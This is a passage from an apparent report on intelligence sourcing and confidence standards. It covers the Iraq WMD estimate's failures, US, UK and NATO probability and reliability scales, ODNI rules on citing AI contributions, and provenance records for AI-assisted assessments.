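Choosing models from different companies is a weak way to get this diversity. The three most correlated pairs among Kohli's judges each combined models from different companies, and the highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Keeping only the best judge from each of the seven families lowered the effective number to 1.93. In the Colombian test, Claude Opus 4.5 answered more like Gemini 3.1 Pro than like Claude Sonnet 4.5, so strong models may resemble each other more than they resemble weaker models from the same company.

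Using a model from a different family to check another model's output also does little to catch errors. Gorbett and colleagues compared pairs within and across five families of open-weight models, using probes, which are simple classifiers that detect from a model's internal activity whether it treats a claim as true. With one kind of probe, pairing across families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but the share of false claims that both accepted rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

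The gain is small because correlation accounts for only about half of false agreement, and chance overlap for the rest. On average, the second model disagreed with about 40% of the more accurate model's errors and missed the rest. These figures come from the probes, and the figures for written answers may differ. False agreement ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, a far larger difference than that between same-family and cross-family pairs.

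### From exam questions to assessments

Most of this evidence comes from questions with one short correct answer. An assessment of the port has no list of options, and much of its quality depends on which facts it includes and how strongly it states them. Two models can make different mistakes in an open-ended answer, which would make their errors easier to spot. They can also leave out the same important fact, which these questions would not detect.

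The few direct comparisons suggest that exam results overstate accuracy. In the Colombian test, the best models got more than 85% of the multiple-choice questions right, but no model scored above 0.45 out of 1 for correctness when it had to write its own answer. Only about half of the laws and rulings the models cited were correct. Manrique and colleagues did not measure whether different models made the same errors in their written answers, which an analyst comparing several drafts would most want to know. Chen's free-answer science questions did show shared failures, but there were only 79 questions, and each still had a definite answer.

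Kim and colleagues cite research by Wenger and Kenett, who found that models' responses to creative tasks were much more similar to each other than people's were. But similar responses don't necessarily contain similar errors. Tieman and Markou compared models' answers by meaning, using a standard measure of similarity, and found that pairs of models whose answers differed more still shared about as many wrong answers on the benchmarks.

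An agency could get a better estimate for its own work by running its models on old questions whose outcomes it now knows, with the documents and search tools its analysts use. It would have to leave out questions whose outcomes the models might have learned in training. In Kohli's test, the effective number stabilized after about 200 questions, but few agencies will have that many past port closures to ask about.

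## What do intelligence sourcing and confidence rules require, and do they work?

Human analysts share mistakes too. In October 2002, the US intelligence agencies jointly judged in a National Intelligence Estimate that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. Investigators who searched the country after the 2003 invasion found no substantial stockpiles and no nuclear programme.

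Two inquiries worked out what had gone wrong. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence published its *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* in 2004, and the WMD Commission, a presidential commission, published its *Case Study* as a chapter of its 2005 report. Both blamed thin evidence, careless handling of sources and a shared assumption that Iraq must be hiding something, and neither found that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgments. The current US rules on sources and confidence grew out of this failure and the attacks of September 11, 2001.

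### Judgments built on judgments

According to the estimate, Iraq had up to 500 metric tons of chemical agents, much of it added in the past year. The claim about recent additions relied largely on an earlier judgment that Iraq might have been moving chemical weapons between sites in the spring of 2002. That judgment relied largely on another, that the presence of a particular tanker truck was a possible sign of chemical or biological weapons activity. Policymakers reading the estimate had no way to tell how much the claim about recent additions depended on the truck.

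Analysts built new judgments mainly on earlier ones without carrying the earlier uncertainty forward, which the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence called layering. The committee accepted that building on earlier work is often useful and objected only to losing the accumulated uncertainty.

US rules now define "likely" as a probability of 55–80%. If a conclusion needs three steps to hold, and each is likely given the ones before it, the chance that all three hold is only 17% to 51% (0.55³ to 0.8³), but someone who reads only the last step still sees the word "likely".

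The satellite images behind the chemical judgment had another flaw. The US more than doubled its imaging of suspected Iraqi weapons sites from 2001 through 2002, but the analysts did not know how much it had grown. They took the new pictures as evidence of new activity, though much of the apparent increase in activity may have come from taking more pictures.

Layering also happened across subjects. A senior chemical weapons analyst told the WMD Commission that he and his colleagues had been "drifting" towards the view that Iraq did not have much of a chemical programme. Then reports arrived that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile laboratories, and the chemical analysts reasoned that a country hiding one kind of weapon was probably hiding the other. Some of the confidence in the estimate's chemical finding therefore came from the evidence for its biological finding, although the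 two looked separate.

The way the agencies wrote the estimate made all this more likely. They began work on September 12 and approved and printed the text on October 1. To save time, the officials in charge started with language from existing papers. They did not send the draft to outside experts, and one of them said later that outsiders would only have been an "amen chorus". He may have been right, since most people who followed Iraq shared the same assumption.

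### One man and about a hundred reports

The reports on mobile laboratories came mostly from an Iraqi chemical engineer code-named Curveball. He talked to a foreign intelligence service, which did not let the Americans question him. It passed his statements to the Defense HUMINT Service, which handled human sources for the US Defense Intelligence Agency. Between January 2000 and September 2001, the Defense HUMINT Service sent out almost 100 reports based on his statements. Three other people supplied one report each.

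| Source | Reports on mobile laboratories | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Curveball | About 100 | The CIA declared his reporting a fabrication in May 2004 |
| A second asylum seeker | 1 | Contradicted his own statement in October 2003 |
| A source linked to the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group | 1 | Defense HUMINT had issued a fabrication notice in May 2002, but analysts still used his report that October |
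| A fourth source | 1 | The commission counted this source as problematic too, but published few details |

Curveball accounted for about 97% of the reports. The estimate attributed the judgment to "multiple sensitive sources", which was literally true but made the evidence look much broader than it was.

In the autumn of 2002, a representative of the foreign service told a CIA division chief that Curveball might be a fabricator. The chief passed the warning on but mistakenly thought it was "no big deal", because he could not imagine that Curveball was "it" and assumed that other sources supported the case.

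Meanwhile the wording became more certain. In December 2000, an intelligence report cited "credible reporting from a single source" and said the agencies could not confirm it. By October 2001, a CIA centre judged that Iraq "continues to produce" at least three biological agents. In September 2002, the CIA director told senators, "we know." The estimate then expressed "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons. Most of the reports received since the first warning came from that same source.

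Some descriptions were also misleading. The estimate called Curveball "credible". The analysts apparently meant that his account was technically plausible, but most readers would take the word to mean that he was trustworthy. Readers did not learn that US officials had been unable to question him freely or that the foreign service had trouble handling him.

Circular reporting occurs when people hear one claim through several channels and mistake the repetition for independent confirmation. Curveball's claims could have misled people this way in several ways. A second foreign service also received his reports and officially stood by them, so anyone who counted both services as support would have counted him twice. After the invasion, US forces found two trailers that the CIA presented as probable mobile weapons plants. Officials showed Curveball photographs, and he identified parts like those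 he had described. But he was the main reason anyone was looking for such trailers, so his identification added almost no independent evidence. Investigators later concluded that the trailers were almost certainly built to produce hydrogen.

Repetition can have a similar effect without circular reporting. The WMD Commission found that a "daily drumbeat" of items in the President's briefing made claims seem confirmed even when all the items came from one source.

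Having the original documents does not prevent errors if nobody evaluates them, as happened with the separate claim that Iraq had sought uranium from Niger. The CIA had three reports on the supposed deal, all derived from one set of forged documents. US agencies obtained copies of the documents in early October 2002 but did not evaluate them for months. When the International Atomic Energy Agency got them, it quickly found misspelled words, wrong titles and a reference to "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday.

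### What Directive 203 requires

Congress responded in 2004 with a law that required regular checks on the quality of intelligence analysis. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees US intelligence agencies, issued the first version of its analytic standards in 2007. The current version is Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015). It contains nine standards for analysts' methods, and the first three deal most directly with the mistakes over Iraq.

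Analysts must describe the quality of their sources, including anything that affects credibility, such as access, motives, possible bias or the age of the information. They must also explain what makes a major judgment uncertain and distinguish the information they received from their own assumptions and conclusions. If a judgment depends on an assumption, they should state the assumption and explain what would follow if it were wrong.

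Directive 203 separates likelihood, which is how probable an event is, from analytic confidence, which is how solid the evidence and reasoning behind the estimate are. An analyst may put the chance of a port closure at 60% after months of good reporting or after one phone call, and a decision-maker would want to know which. To prevent confusion, ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence.

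To express likelihood, analysts choose from two sets of words with fixed numerical ranges. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) sets out a similar scale, the Probability Yardstick. The table shows the closest terms side by side.

| US terms | US range | Closest UK term | UK range (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | Above 0 to 5% |
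| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40% to below 50% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% | Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95% to below 100% |

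An event with a 40% chance is "unlikely" on the American scale and a "realistic possibility" on the British one, even though the two scales look similar. These phrases would probably give policymakers quite different impressions. The British scale also has gaps between its ranges so, taken literally, it has no term for a chance of exactly 50%.

The two countries differ more on confidence. British analysts use a tool to evaluate the information they have, how rigorously they examined it, and how complex and changeable the situation is. They then rate their confidence as high, moderate or low and explain the rating. Directive 203 lists similar factors but does not define the three levels.

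### What Directive 206 requires

ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* (Directive 206), also from January 2015, sets the rules for citing sources and gives analysts three main tools.

Analysts must add a source reference citation, which is a numbered endnote, whenever they mention a source or a specific part of the analysis depends on one. The note gives the originator, an identifier for finding the document, the title, date, page and classification. It should cite the most original source that contains the information in a usable form, so an analyst who reads about a port notice in another agency's summary should normally cite the notice.

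A source descriptor is a short note on how good a single source is and why. For intelligence and diplomatic reports, the analyst must take the descriptor from the report itself, and must flag and justify any substantial change. This should prevent an analyst from calling a source "credible" when the reporter wrote "we have not met this man".

A source summary statement evaluates the sources as a group. It should cover the strengths and weaknesses of the evidence, identify the sources that matter most to the key judgments, and note which sources meaningfully corroborate or contradict each other.

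In Curveball's case, the summary statement would have been the most useful of these. Nearly 100 reports, each with its own identifier, could have filled a long list of endnotes and made the judgment look well sourced, though they all came from one person. Citing the most original document available might not have helped, because that may be an agency's published report, and the same person can be behind dozens of those. A sentence such as "this judgment depends almost entirely on one defector whom US officials have not been able to question" would have shown policymakers how weak the sourcing was. Yet ODNI requires endnotes and only "strongly encourages" summary statements.

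Directive 206 also covers sources that may disappear. If analysts cite a web page, a phone call or the transcript of a chat session, their agency must generally keep a record of it for at least a year.

The requirements apply only to types of assessment that agencies have put on an official list, and agencies can request exemptions. Public versions omit the sourcing information. In a crisis or a time-sensitive military operation, an agency can send out an assessment without full sourcing and reissue it with the sources up to 30 days later. This may be unavoidable, but it can leave readers without sources when they have the least time to ask questions. If the report on the Chinese ship's cargo had qualified for this exception, the boarding could have ended weeks before readers received the citations.

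Neither directive has changed much since 2015. ODNI has made technical amendments to Directive 203, including a requirement for annual training, and the official web page *IC Analytic Standards* dates the latest approval to June 2023. In July 2026, the Federation of American Scientists' list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, still dated both directives to January 2015. It also included a newer standard on citing public and commercial information and a directive on AI. More changes may come, since ODNI's own *Intelligence Community Directives* carried a notice in April 2026 that all of these policies were under review for compliance with "Executive direction".

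### NATO's letters and numbers

NATO members use a shorter code for individual reports. They rate the source with a letter and the information with a number, so a probably true report from a usually reliable source gets B2.

| Letter | Reliability of the source | Number | Credibility of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
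| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | 6 | Truth cannot be judged |

It is sensible to rate the source separately from the information, because a claim can be false even if it comes from a good source, or true even if it comes from a liar. But the top credibility rating depends on confirmation by other sources, and circular reporting looks like confirmation. An officer who sees the same claim from two foreign services may give it a 1, the top rating, without knowing that both services talked to the same man.

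### One judgment written by the rules

Imagine that no AI is involved in the port case, and a tired analyst writes: "Multiple sources indicate with high confidence that the port is likely to close." The sentence mixes confidence with likelihood, gives no time frame and hides the number of sources. A version that follows the US rules might read:

> The port will probably close to cargo ships within 30 days. We have low confidence in this judgment because it depends mainly on one official notice, and we have not spoken to the harbour master. The notice, dated June 3, announces "restricted" access to all four berths from June 10. A dock union official says that managers have told crews to stay at home from that date. Two newspaper stories repeat the notice and add no independent support. We assume that "restricted" applies to cargo ships. If it applies only to ferries, closure is unlikely. An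 order for harbour pilots to stop work would make closure more likely.

"Probably" means the closure has a 55–80% chance of happening. A separate sentence gives the confidence level and the reason for it. The facts come with their sources, the assumption is stated openly, and readers know which news to watch for. The 2002 estimate lacked statements like the remark about the newspapers.

The endnote for the notice would name the port authority as originator and give the notice's number, title, date and page. A descriptor might add that the harbour master controls access to the berths but has twice announced restrictions and lifted them within days. An analyst might rate the notice B2 on the NATO scale. The newspaper stories would not raise it to B1, because they are based on the notice.

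Two careful analysts could still disagree about the label. One might call the confidence moderate because the union official offers some separate support, and Directive 203 contains no definition that would settle it. The explanation after "because" is therefore more useful than the label. The 2002 estimate also had labels, "high confidence" on biological weapons and "moderate confidence" on the nuclear programme, but they did not protect readers from its errors.

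### What readers take "unlikely" to mean

A standard list of probability words helps only if readers attach roughly the same probability to each word. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) tested this with 924 members of the public, about half of them from Australia. Each participant read eight statements from US intelligence reports, such as a prediction that the situation in Afghanistan would "very likely" continue to deteriorate. For each statement, they gave their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability the writer had in mind.

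The researchers measured how much each participant's range overlapped with the official one. If a participant took "very unlikely" to mean 1–15% and the official range is 5–20%, the two ranges share 10 points (5% to 15%) and together span 19 (1% to 20%), so the overlap is 10/19, or 53%.

The average overlap was 32% with words alone and 66% when the numbers appeared in brackets after the words, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)". Putting the numbers in a separate table or in a box that appeared under the mouse pointer produced no substantial improvement. In an earlier study that Wintle and colleagues cite, participants opened a linked table only about one time in eight.

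These percentages somewhat understate readers' accuracy, because the measure penalises narrow answers as well as wrong ones. Someone who takes "likely" to mean 60–70% is entirely within the official range of 55–80% but scores an overlap of only 40%. Still, all the groups were scored the same way, so the advantage of the brackets is real. Brackets also take very little effort to add. In the port example, writing "probably (55–80%)" would take a few extra characters.

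Participants had the most trouble with "unlikely". Its official range extends to 45%, which may surprise people who use the word for things they don't expect to happen. Policymakers might do better than the public because they see these terms often, but Wintle and colleagues point to research in which weather forecasters, despite their training, translated probability words differently when the context changed.

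One solution is to choose words and ranges that match how people already use them. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015) built such lists from how people interpreted the terms numerically. Their climate science list worked better than the one that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, uses in its reports. They also built a list from the answers of a small group of Canadian intelligence analysts and tested it on a small group of British analysts. The British yardstick already follows this principle to some extent, since its designers used academic research to choose terms and ranges that fit ordinary usage.

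Analysts do not always follow the lists either. *Towards an Evidence-Based Approach to Communicating Uncertainty in Intelligence Analysis* (Dhami, 2018) found that they used a wide variety of expressions, left out some of the standard ones and sometimes used others with a meaning different from the official one. An analyst who quotes a colleague's "likely" in a new assessment may pass on a probability that the colleague did not intend.

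The UK government argues against using only numbers, on the grounds that most judgments do not come from quantitative data and a figure such as 55% would make them look more precise than they are. This objection is fair against a single figure but much weaker against a range. The official definitions already assign a range to each word, so printing that range beside the word claims no extra precision.

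### Confidence in what?

Readers and writers have had even more trouble with confidence levels. National Intelligence University (2024), a US government institution that trains intelligence officers, reported that as of April 2019 most agencies agreed on the labels high, moderate and low but not on what should determine them. All of them gave most weight to source quality, and some also considered the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the possibility of deception. Many products seemed to default to "moderate".

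The idea of using two scales is much older than the Iraq estimate. In 1976 the Defense Intelligence Agency experimented with percentages for the probability of a judgment and letters for confidence in the source material, but it later dropped the scheme. In 2013, after senior readers complained, a deputy director of national intelligence ordered separate statements of probability and confidence in the President's briefing and some other products. The rule became general in 2015, but National Intelligence University reported that it did not end the confusion.

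Stating confidence in its own sentence cannot fully separate it from probability, because weak evidence should also affect the probability. The university's paper gives an imaginary example in which analysts judge that one country "almost certainly" will invade another tomorrow but have low confidence in that judgment. It calls the combination nonsensical.

An analyst's current probability for a judgment should equal the average of the probabilities that future evidence might lead to. If it is 97%, the chance that new evidence will lower it to 50% or less can be at most 6%, because a higher chance would pull the average below 97%. An analyst who thinks new evidence could easily overturn the judgment should therefore choose a weaker term than "almost certainly".

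The combination can still make sense if confidence refers only to the reports at hand. Suppose the only report about tomorrow's port operations is a vague rumour, but the port has opened every day for thirty years. The analyst can be almost certain that it will open tomorrow, even though the report is very poor.

Friedman and Zeckhauser (2017) argue in *Analytic Confidence* that the word "confidence" covers at least three things: the reliability of the available evidence, the range of reasonable opinion (how far apart sensible people's estimates could be), and responsiveness (how much the estimate might change with new information). These can vary independently. For example, the evidence on the port might be excellent today, but the harbour board's vote on Friday could still change the estimate greatly.

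Each meaning of "low confidence" supports a different decision. If a vote on Friday is likely to change the estimate, a shipping company might wait until then before diverting its vessels. If sensible experts disagree and no new information is coming, waiting will not help. The company can't tell from the label alone which case applies, but it could if the assessment mentioned the vote.

Some evidence suggests that people can handle these distinctions. The published version of the same paper, *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making*, reports two experiments. In the first, each meaning of confidence had its own effect on how national security professionals evaluated high-stakes decisions. In the second, people with no experience of assessing uncertainty could consistently tell the three meanings apart when making political forecasts. The vague definitions may therefore be more of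 a problem than the idea of stating confidence separately.

But people who are not given such explanations often misread the labels. Duke (2023) warns in *Probability and confidence* that decision-makers may misinterpret how confidence levels relate to probability phrases. In other experiments, confidence terms shifted readers' best estimates more than they widened the range around those estimates, the opposite of what correct understanding should produce. A policymaker who reads "probably" followed by "low confidence" may conclude that the event is less likely.

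National Intelligence University listed four options for confidence levels: improve the guidance, rebuild the concept, replace it or do nothing. Britain has since published clearer criteria, and US agencies could adopt similar ones. They could also drop the confidence label and keep the explanation after "because", which would lose very little in cases like the port.

### Letters and numbers that disagree

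The NATO code has a similar weakness. It gives no percentages for terms such as "usually reliable" or "possibly true", and two officers may draw the line between B and C in different places. Irwin and Mandel criticised this vagueness in work for NATO's research group SAS-114, which studied how intelligence organisations assess and communicate uncertainty.

*Meta-informational cue inconsistency and judgment of information accuracy* (Mandel, Irwin and colleagues, 2022) tested how professional analysts interpret the code. In two experiments, with 25 and 27 analysts, participants saw all 36 combinations of letter and number and estimated the probability that the information was accurate. The further apart the two ratings were, the less the analysts agreed with each other, and the less consistent their own answers were when they saw the same combination again.

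A B2 is therefore fairly easy to interpret, but an A5 or E1 is not. These mixed ratings are the reason for having two scales. If a trusted source reports something that seems improbable, a sentence explaining why will help the reader more than the code alone. The samples were small, and the analysts saw only the ratings, not the reports.

### Do the rules make assessments more accurate?

These experiments measure how people understand words and codes, not whether agencies that follow the rules make fewer mistakes. Testing that would require comparing similar assessments written with and without the rules. This would be hard to arrange because the US rules apply to all the agencies at once, and many judgments are never clearly shown to be right or wrong.

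ODNI grades finished assessments against the standards of Directive 203, and in principle those grades could be compared with what later happened. But van Gelder (2019), in *The ODNI Rating Scale*, questions whether the grading is reliable (different graders reach similar scores) and valid (the scores measure the quality of the analysis). An assessment could earn good marks for its endnotes and careful wording and still be wrong. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence made the same point about analysis in general, noting that skilful work can reach a false conclusion and careless work a true one.

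The case for the sourcing rules rests mainly on past failures. If the 2002 estimate had followed them properly, it would have told policymakers how much depended on Curveball and how little the analysts knew about him. It might still have reached the same conclusion. The WMD Commission thought policymakers might have believed him anyway, but they would at least have known the risk. The rules would have done less to correct the assumption that Iraq was hiding weapons, because analysts explained away contrary evidence as Iraqi deception. Directive 203 also requires analysts to consider alternative explanations, but an analyst who is already convinced can meet that requirement with a token paragraph.

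The case for standard probability terms is stronger, because they let an agency check its own record. If analysts use "likely" to mean 55–80%, then the events they call likely should happen 55–80% of the time over many judgments. This match between stated probabilities and outcomes is called calibration. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, checked 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports and found that they were well calibrated. The errors that remained came mostly from underconfidence. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show that assigning probabilities improved the forecasts, but without those probabilities nobody could have detected the underconfidence.

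## How can an AI contribution be cited and traced to its sources?

The 2015 sourcing rules were written on the assumption that a reader who doubts a claim can check what the analyst saw. That works for a cable or a newspaper but works badly for an AI model's answer, because the same question may produce a different answer tomorrow, and the company that runs the model may have replaced it by then. The answer can also mix information from a document with information from the model's training. NISO (2026), a US body that sets standards for libraries and publishers, points out that the first AI tools gave poor or no support for linking their outputs to sources.

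Naming the model that produced a claim doesn't let readers trace the claim to its sources. The Scholarly Kitchen (2026), a blog on academic publishing, distinguishes crediting someone from giving a reference, using a famous line of Isaac Newton's as its example. Newton's name credits him, but a reader who wants to check the line needs the volume and page of his published letters. Even those don't lead to the origin of the phrase, since versions of it go back to the 12th century. "Source: Copilot" is also a credit, which warns readers that the material came from an AI but gives them nothing to look up.

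### What Standard 206-01 asks for

ODNI's main rules on citing AI are in Intelligence Community Standard 206-01, which covers public information, commercial data and the intelligence that analysts make from them. ODNI signed it on December 2, 2024, to replace a 2017 version that was not public, according to Federal News Network. That version did not mention AI, according to a commentary by Pangea Research.

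| Situation | What the citation should contain |
|---|---|
| An AI system contributed | The system's name, model version and relevant settings, where its training data came from, and how well it performs |
| The provider is not the original source | Who created or owns the original data, where it is hosted, and any changes or additions |
| The source may change or vanish | The most stable location available |

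The entries on AI follow Zubic's *ICS 206–01*, a summary for practitioners, and the other two entries follow Pangea Research. The standard also keeps Directive 206's one-year minimum for storing sources that may disappear. Zubic adds that the period is longer for lasting products such as National Intelligence Estimates.

These requirements suit some systems better than others. For software that counts ships in satellite images, the developer can measure precision (the share of its detections that really are ships) and recall (the share of the real ships that it detects), and both numbers help a reader decide how far to trust a count of 14. A general-purpose language model has no such pair of numbers. It may translate newspaper articles almost perfectly and still make mistakes with harbour regulations, so a performance figure is useful only if it comes from similar work. If the model's developer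 has not disclosed the training data, the accurate entry is "not disclosed".

The standard's own example for generative AI, which Mason reproduces in *Reliable and Verifiable OSINT*, is rather thin. It names an imaginary platform and gives the prompt, which asks for a formal report on Beijing and its history, with citations from *National Geographic*. Although the example is meant as a source descriptor, it doesn't describe the source's quality. It also doesn't show whether the model consulted *National Geographic* or only produced plausible references. The prompt is still useful, because readers can see from it that nobody asked about, say, the city's current politics, and won't take their absence from the report as a finding.

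How much sourcing an analyst must provide depends on the product. Pangea Research describes three levels. A full assessment needs citations and descriptions of source quality, a daily media summary needs to identify where each item came from, and an internal research database needs only good metadata. Lighter sourcing saves work but is risky with AI. If a later search returns a thinly sourced summary, the analyst has to describe its sourcing, which nobody did properly when the summary was new.

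The standard may also not cover AI summaries of classified material. A trainer quoted by Federal News Network says it applies to all-source analysis, which combines open and secret material, but its subject is still public and commercial information. If a model inside an agency condenses forty classified cables, analysts have to rely on the general sourcing rules and a separate directive about AI. Jason Barrett, the official responsible for open-source intelligence, seems to have expected more rules. He called the standard "the first of several updates" that the guidance would need, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *IC Adopts New Standards for Open-Source Intelligence*.

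### What Directive 505 adds

ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), or Directive 505, applies to AI that US intelligence agencies develop, buy or use, whatever material the AI works on. Agencies must tell recipients when AI has produced or "substantially influenced" the data they receive. They must keep data traceable from an AI system's inputs to its outputs "to the maximum extent practicable". They must also enter each of their models in a central registry that other agencies can search.

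ODNI does not define "substantially influenced". In the port case, the term clearly covers a machine translation of the only official notice but not a spelling check. The hardest case is the software that ranked the dredging call so low that nobody listened to it. It may have influenced the assessment more than any other system, but it produced no text to label. Its influence would be visible only in a log of what it discarded.

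The directive suggests a watermark as one way to notify recipients. A text watermark is usually a statistical pattern in word choice that software can detect. The Federation of American Scientists' *Strengthening Information Integrity with Provenance for AI-Generated Text Using ‘Fuzzy Provenance’ Solutions* notes that paraphrasing removes the pattern and that an adversary can imitate it. Analysts paraphrase constantly, so a plain, visible label beside the claim would be better, although people can drop that too.

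The registry describes models but does not by itself show where they were used. It might confirm that a version of a translation model exists and identify who is responsible for it. An agency would need records of each use to find out which assessments relied on that version. ODNI left its chief AI officer to decide, in consultation with the agencies, what the registry entries should contain.

The exceptions are broad:

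- Free, public AI tools are exempt from everything except the risk management rules if agencies use them unmodified, lawfully and on the same terms as everyone else.
- Testing a product before buying it is exempt, as long as nobody uses it in operations.
- AI that a parent department provides is exempt if it is not used for intelligence and does not run on intelligence networks.
- Agencies need not notify recipients if operations, security or the protection of sources and methods prevent it.
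- Models that are too secret for the central registry can go in separate ones.

The first exception is the strangest, because an agency knows less about a free public chatbot than about almost any other system, yet using one comes with the fewest duties. This is probably because an agency can't audit a model it doesn't control. Standard 206-01 still requires a citation if the chatbot's answer appears in a finished assessment. But the directive would not require a label on the same answer in an email to a colleague, which is how the invented West Ham match began to spread.

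### What changed in 2026

In July 2026, the Federation of American Scientists' list of ODNI directives still showed the original dates for both documents. ODNI had made a technical amendment to Directive 505 to align it with the president's orders ending federal diversity programmes.

In June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinded National Security Memorandum 25, President Biden's 2024 policy on AI in national security, and "associated guidance". Directive 505 refers to the Biden memorandum for its impact assessments and for the minimum content of its risk management framework, so those parts have lost their basis. The duties to notify recipients, keep data traceable and register models do not depend on that memorandum, because ODNI issued the directive under several laws and an older executive order. These duties seem to remain in force, though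 a lawyer could dispute what counts as "associated guidance".

They may change. In a memorandum, the White House ordered a new policy on governing AI in national security systems within 90 days, making it due in September, and told the agencies to revise their own policies to match and review them every year. ODNI was already working on a policy framework and standards to speed up the adoption of AI, according to Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies’ AI adoption* (2026). The memorandum calls for rigorous testing and for AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, but does not mention citation or traceability.

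### Source, tool or co-author?

The two documents reflect different ideas of what an AI output is. Pangea Research reads Standard 206-01 as treating AI like a human source, with training data corresponding to the source's access to information, measured accuracy to its reliability, and known failures and biases to its limitations. The American Psychological Association's citation style has moved in a similar direction. Augusta University's *AI Citation Guide* (2026) explains that, since September 2025, the style has recommended citing the specific chat, with a link, instead of just the tool. The reference lists the AI company as the author.

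A human source has seen or heard something, but a model that summarises a harbour master's notice has no access to the port except through that notice. An analyst who cites the model and the notice as separate sources counts the same evidence twice.

Directive 505 leans towards treating AI as a tool, because intelligence staff remain "responsible and accountable" for analysis that draws on it. In practice, this can mean disclosing AI use in a statement, as *Citation & Disclosure* from the Naval Postgraduate School, a US military university, recommends to students. The statement covers their permission to use AI, which tool they used, why and how they used it, and how they dealt with the risks. The endnotes can then cite the original documents directly. But one general statement doesn't show which sentences came from the model. People don't cite calculators because anyone can repeat the sum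 and get the same result, which is often not possible with a language model.

A third view is that generative AI has become a kind of co-author, since a model that proposes hypotheses or drafts key judgments also frames the question. People who hold this view want analysts to mark the model's contribution and disclose the prompts. That contribution is hard to measure, because after three rounds of editing a paragraph may contain none of the model's words and still follow its argument. A model also can't take responsibility as a co-author does, so when MPs wanted to know where the West Ham match came from, they had to question the chief constable.

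| View | The citation for a claim about the port | What a reader might miss |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The model, its version, the date, the prompt, and its accuracy on similar notices | The harbour master's notice is the only evidence |
| Tool | The notice, with a general statement that the analyst used AI to translate and summarise it | Which sentences the AI wrote |
| Co-author | The notice, with marks on the passages the model drafted, the prompts, and the analyst's changes | How good the model is at this kind of work |

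No single view of the model's role fits every step, so it is best to describe what the model did at each one. When it translates a notice, it works as a tool, and the notice is the source. When it states a fact from memory, without a document, the model is the only source, and a poor one, because nobody can find out where it learned the fact. The West Ham match seems to have been a claim of this kind. When the model drafts a key judgment, it is most useful to mark its text as a co-author's, because reviewers can then ask what the analyst would have written without the draft.

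### How to build the record

An endnote is too short to hold all of this detail, so it has to refer to a separate record. Building that record starts with splitting the input into separate claims and giving each an identifier. A summary of the port notice, for example, might contain a date, a list of berths and the word "closed", and only one of these may be wrong. If someone rewrites a claim, the new version gets its own identifier and a link to the old one.

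The next step is to connect the claims to whatever produced them. In 2013, the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, published a general format for this called PROV. It has three basic elements, linked by a small set of relations. An entity is a thing, such as a document, an image or a single claim. An activity, such as a translation, happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent is a person, organisation or piece of software with some responsibility for an activity. This category includes AI agents but is broader.

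| Relation in PROV | In the port example |
|---|---|
| used | The translation run read the saved copy of the notice |
| wasGeneratedBy | The English text came out of the translation run |
| wasAssociatedWith | The translation model carried out the run |
| actedOnBehalfOf | The model was working for the analyst who requested the translation |
| wasDerivedFrom | The English text is based on the notice |

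Together these links form a lineage graph. A reader can trace a claim in the assessment back through its derivations to its earliest source, which should be an original one, such as the harbour master's notice.

The difference between "used" and "wasDerivedFrom" is important for AI. Software can automatically log that a model received ten documents ("used"), but somebody has to work out which two the answer depends on ("wasDerivedFrom"). A system that lists all ten as sources will produce long endnotes that look impressive but are mostly irrelevant.

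PROV predates today's language models, so it has no special terms for prompts or model calls. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends PROV with these terms for work that AI agents do in several steps. It defines a prompt as a kind of entity and a model call as a kind of activity. When one agent's answer goes into the next agent's prompt, the graph links the two steps, so an investigator can find the step where a wrong claim first appeared.

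Each model call also needs its own record. RiskTemplate (2026), a risk management site, lists what to include in its explanation of generative AI guidance from NIST, the US standards institute: the model version, the exact prompt, the documents retrieved, the time, and any human review or changes before delivery. The record should also include the hidden instructions that many systems add to the user's question, because an instruction such as "be brief" can remove a caveat without the analyst knowing why.

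Most systems that search documents first cut them into short pieces, often called chunks, and give the model only the chunks that seem relevant. FINOS, an open-source software foundation for the financial industry, recommends that each chunk have its own identifier and keep the title, author and page of its document. It also recommends an auditable link between each chunk and the part of the answer based on it.

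Much of the information needed for a citation already exists when the model answers. The retrieval software can identify which chunks it fetched, and Barking Iguana's *Exam Room · AI Practitioner* describes a citation as that information "carried through to the interface instead of discarded on the way". Its example is an Amazon service that matches each stretch of an answer with the text behind it. These citations depend on one placeholder in the template for the model's instructions, so a developer who rewrites the template to improve the style could lose them by accident.

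### A complete record for one port input

In this imaginary example, the analysts receive an AI summary of the harbour master's notice, and the summary's second claim is about access to the berths.

| Field | Entry |
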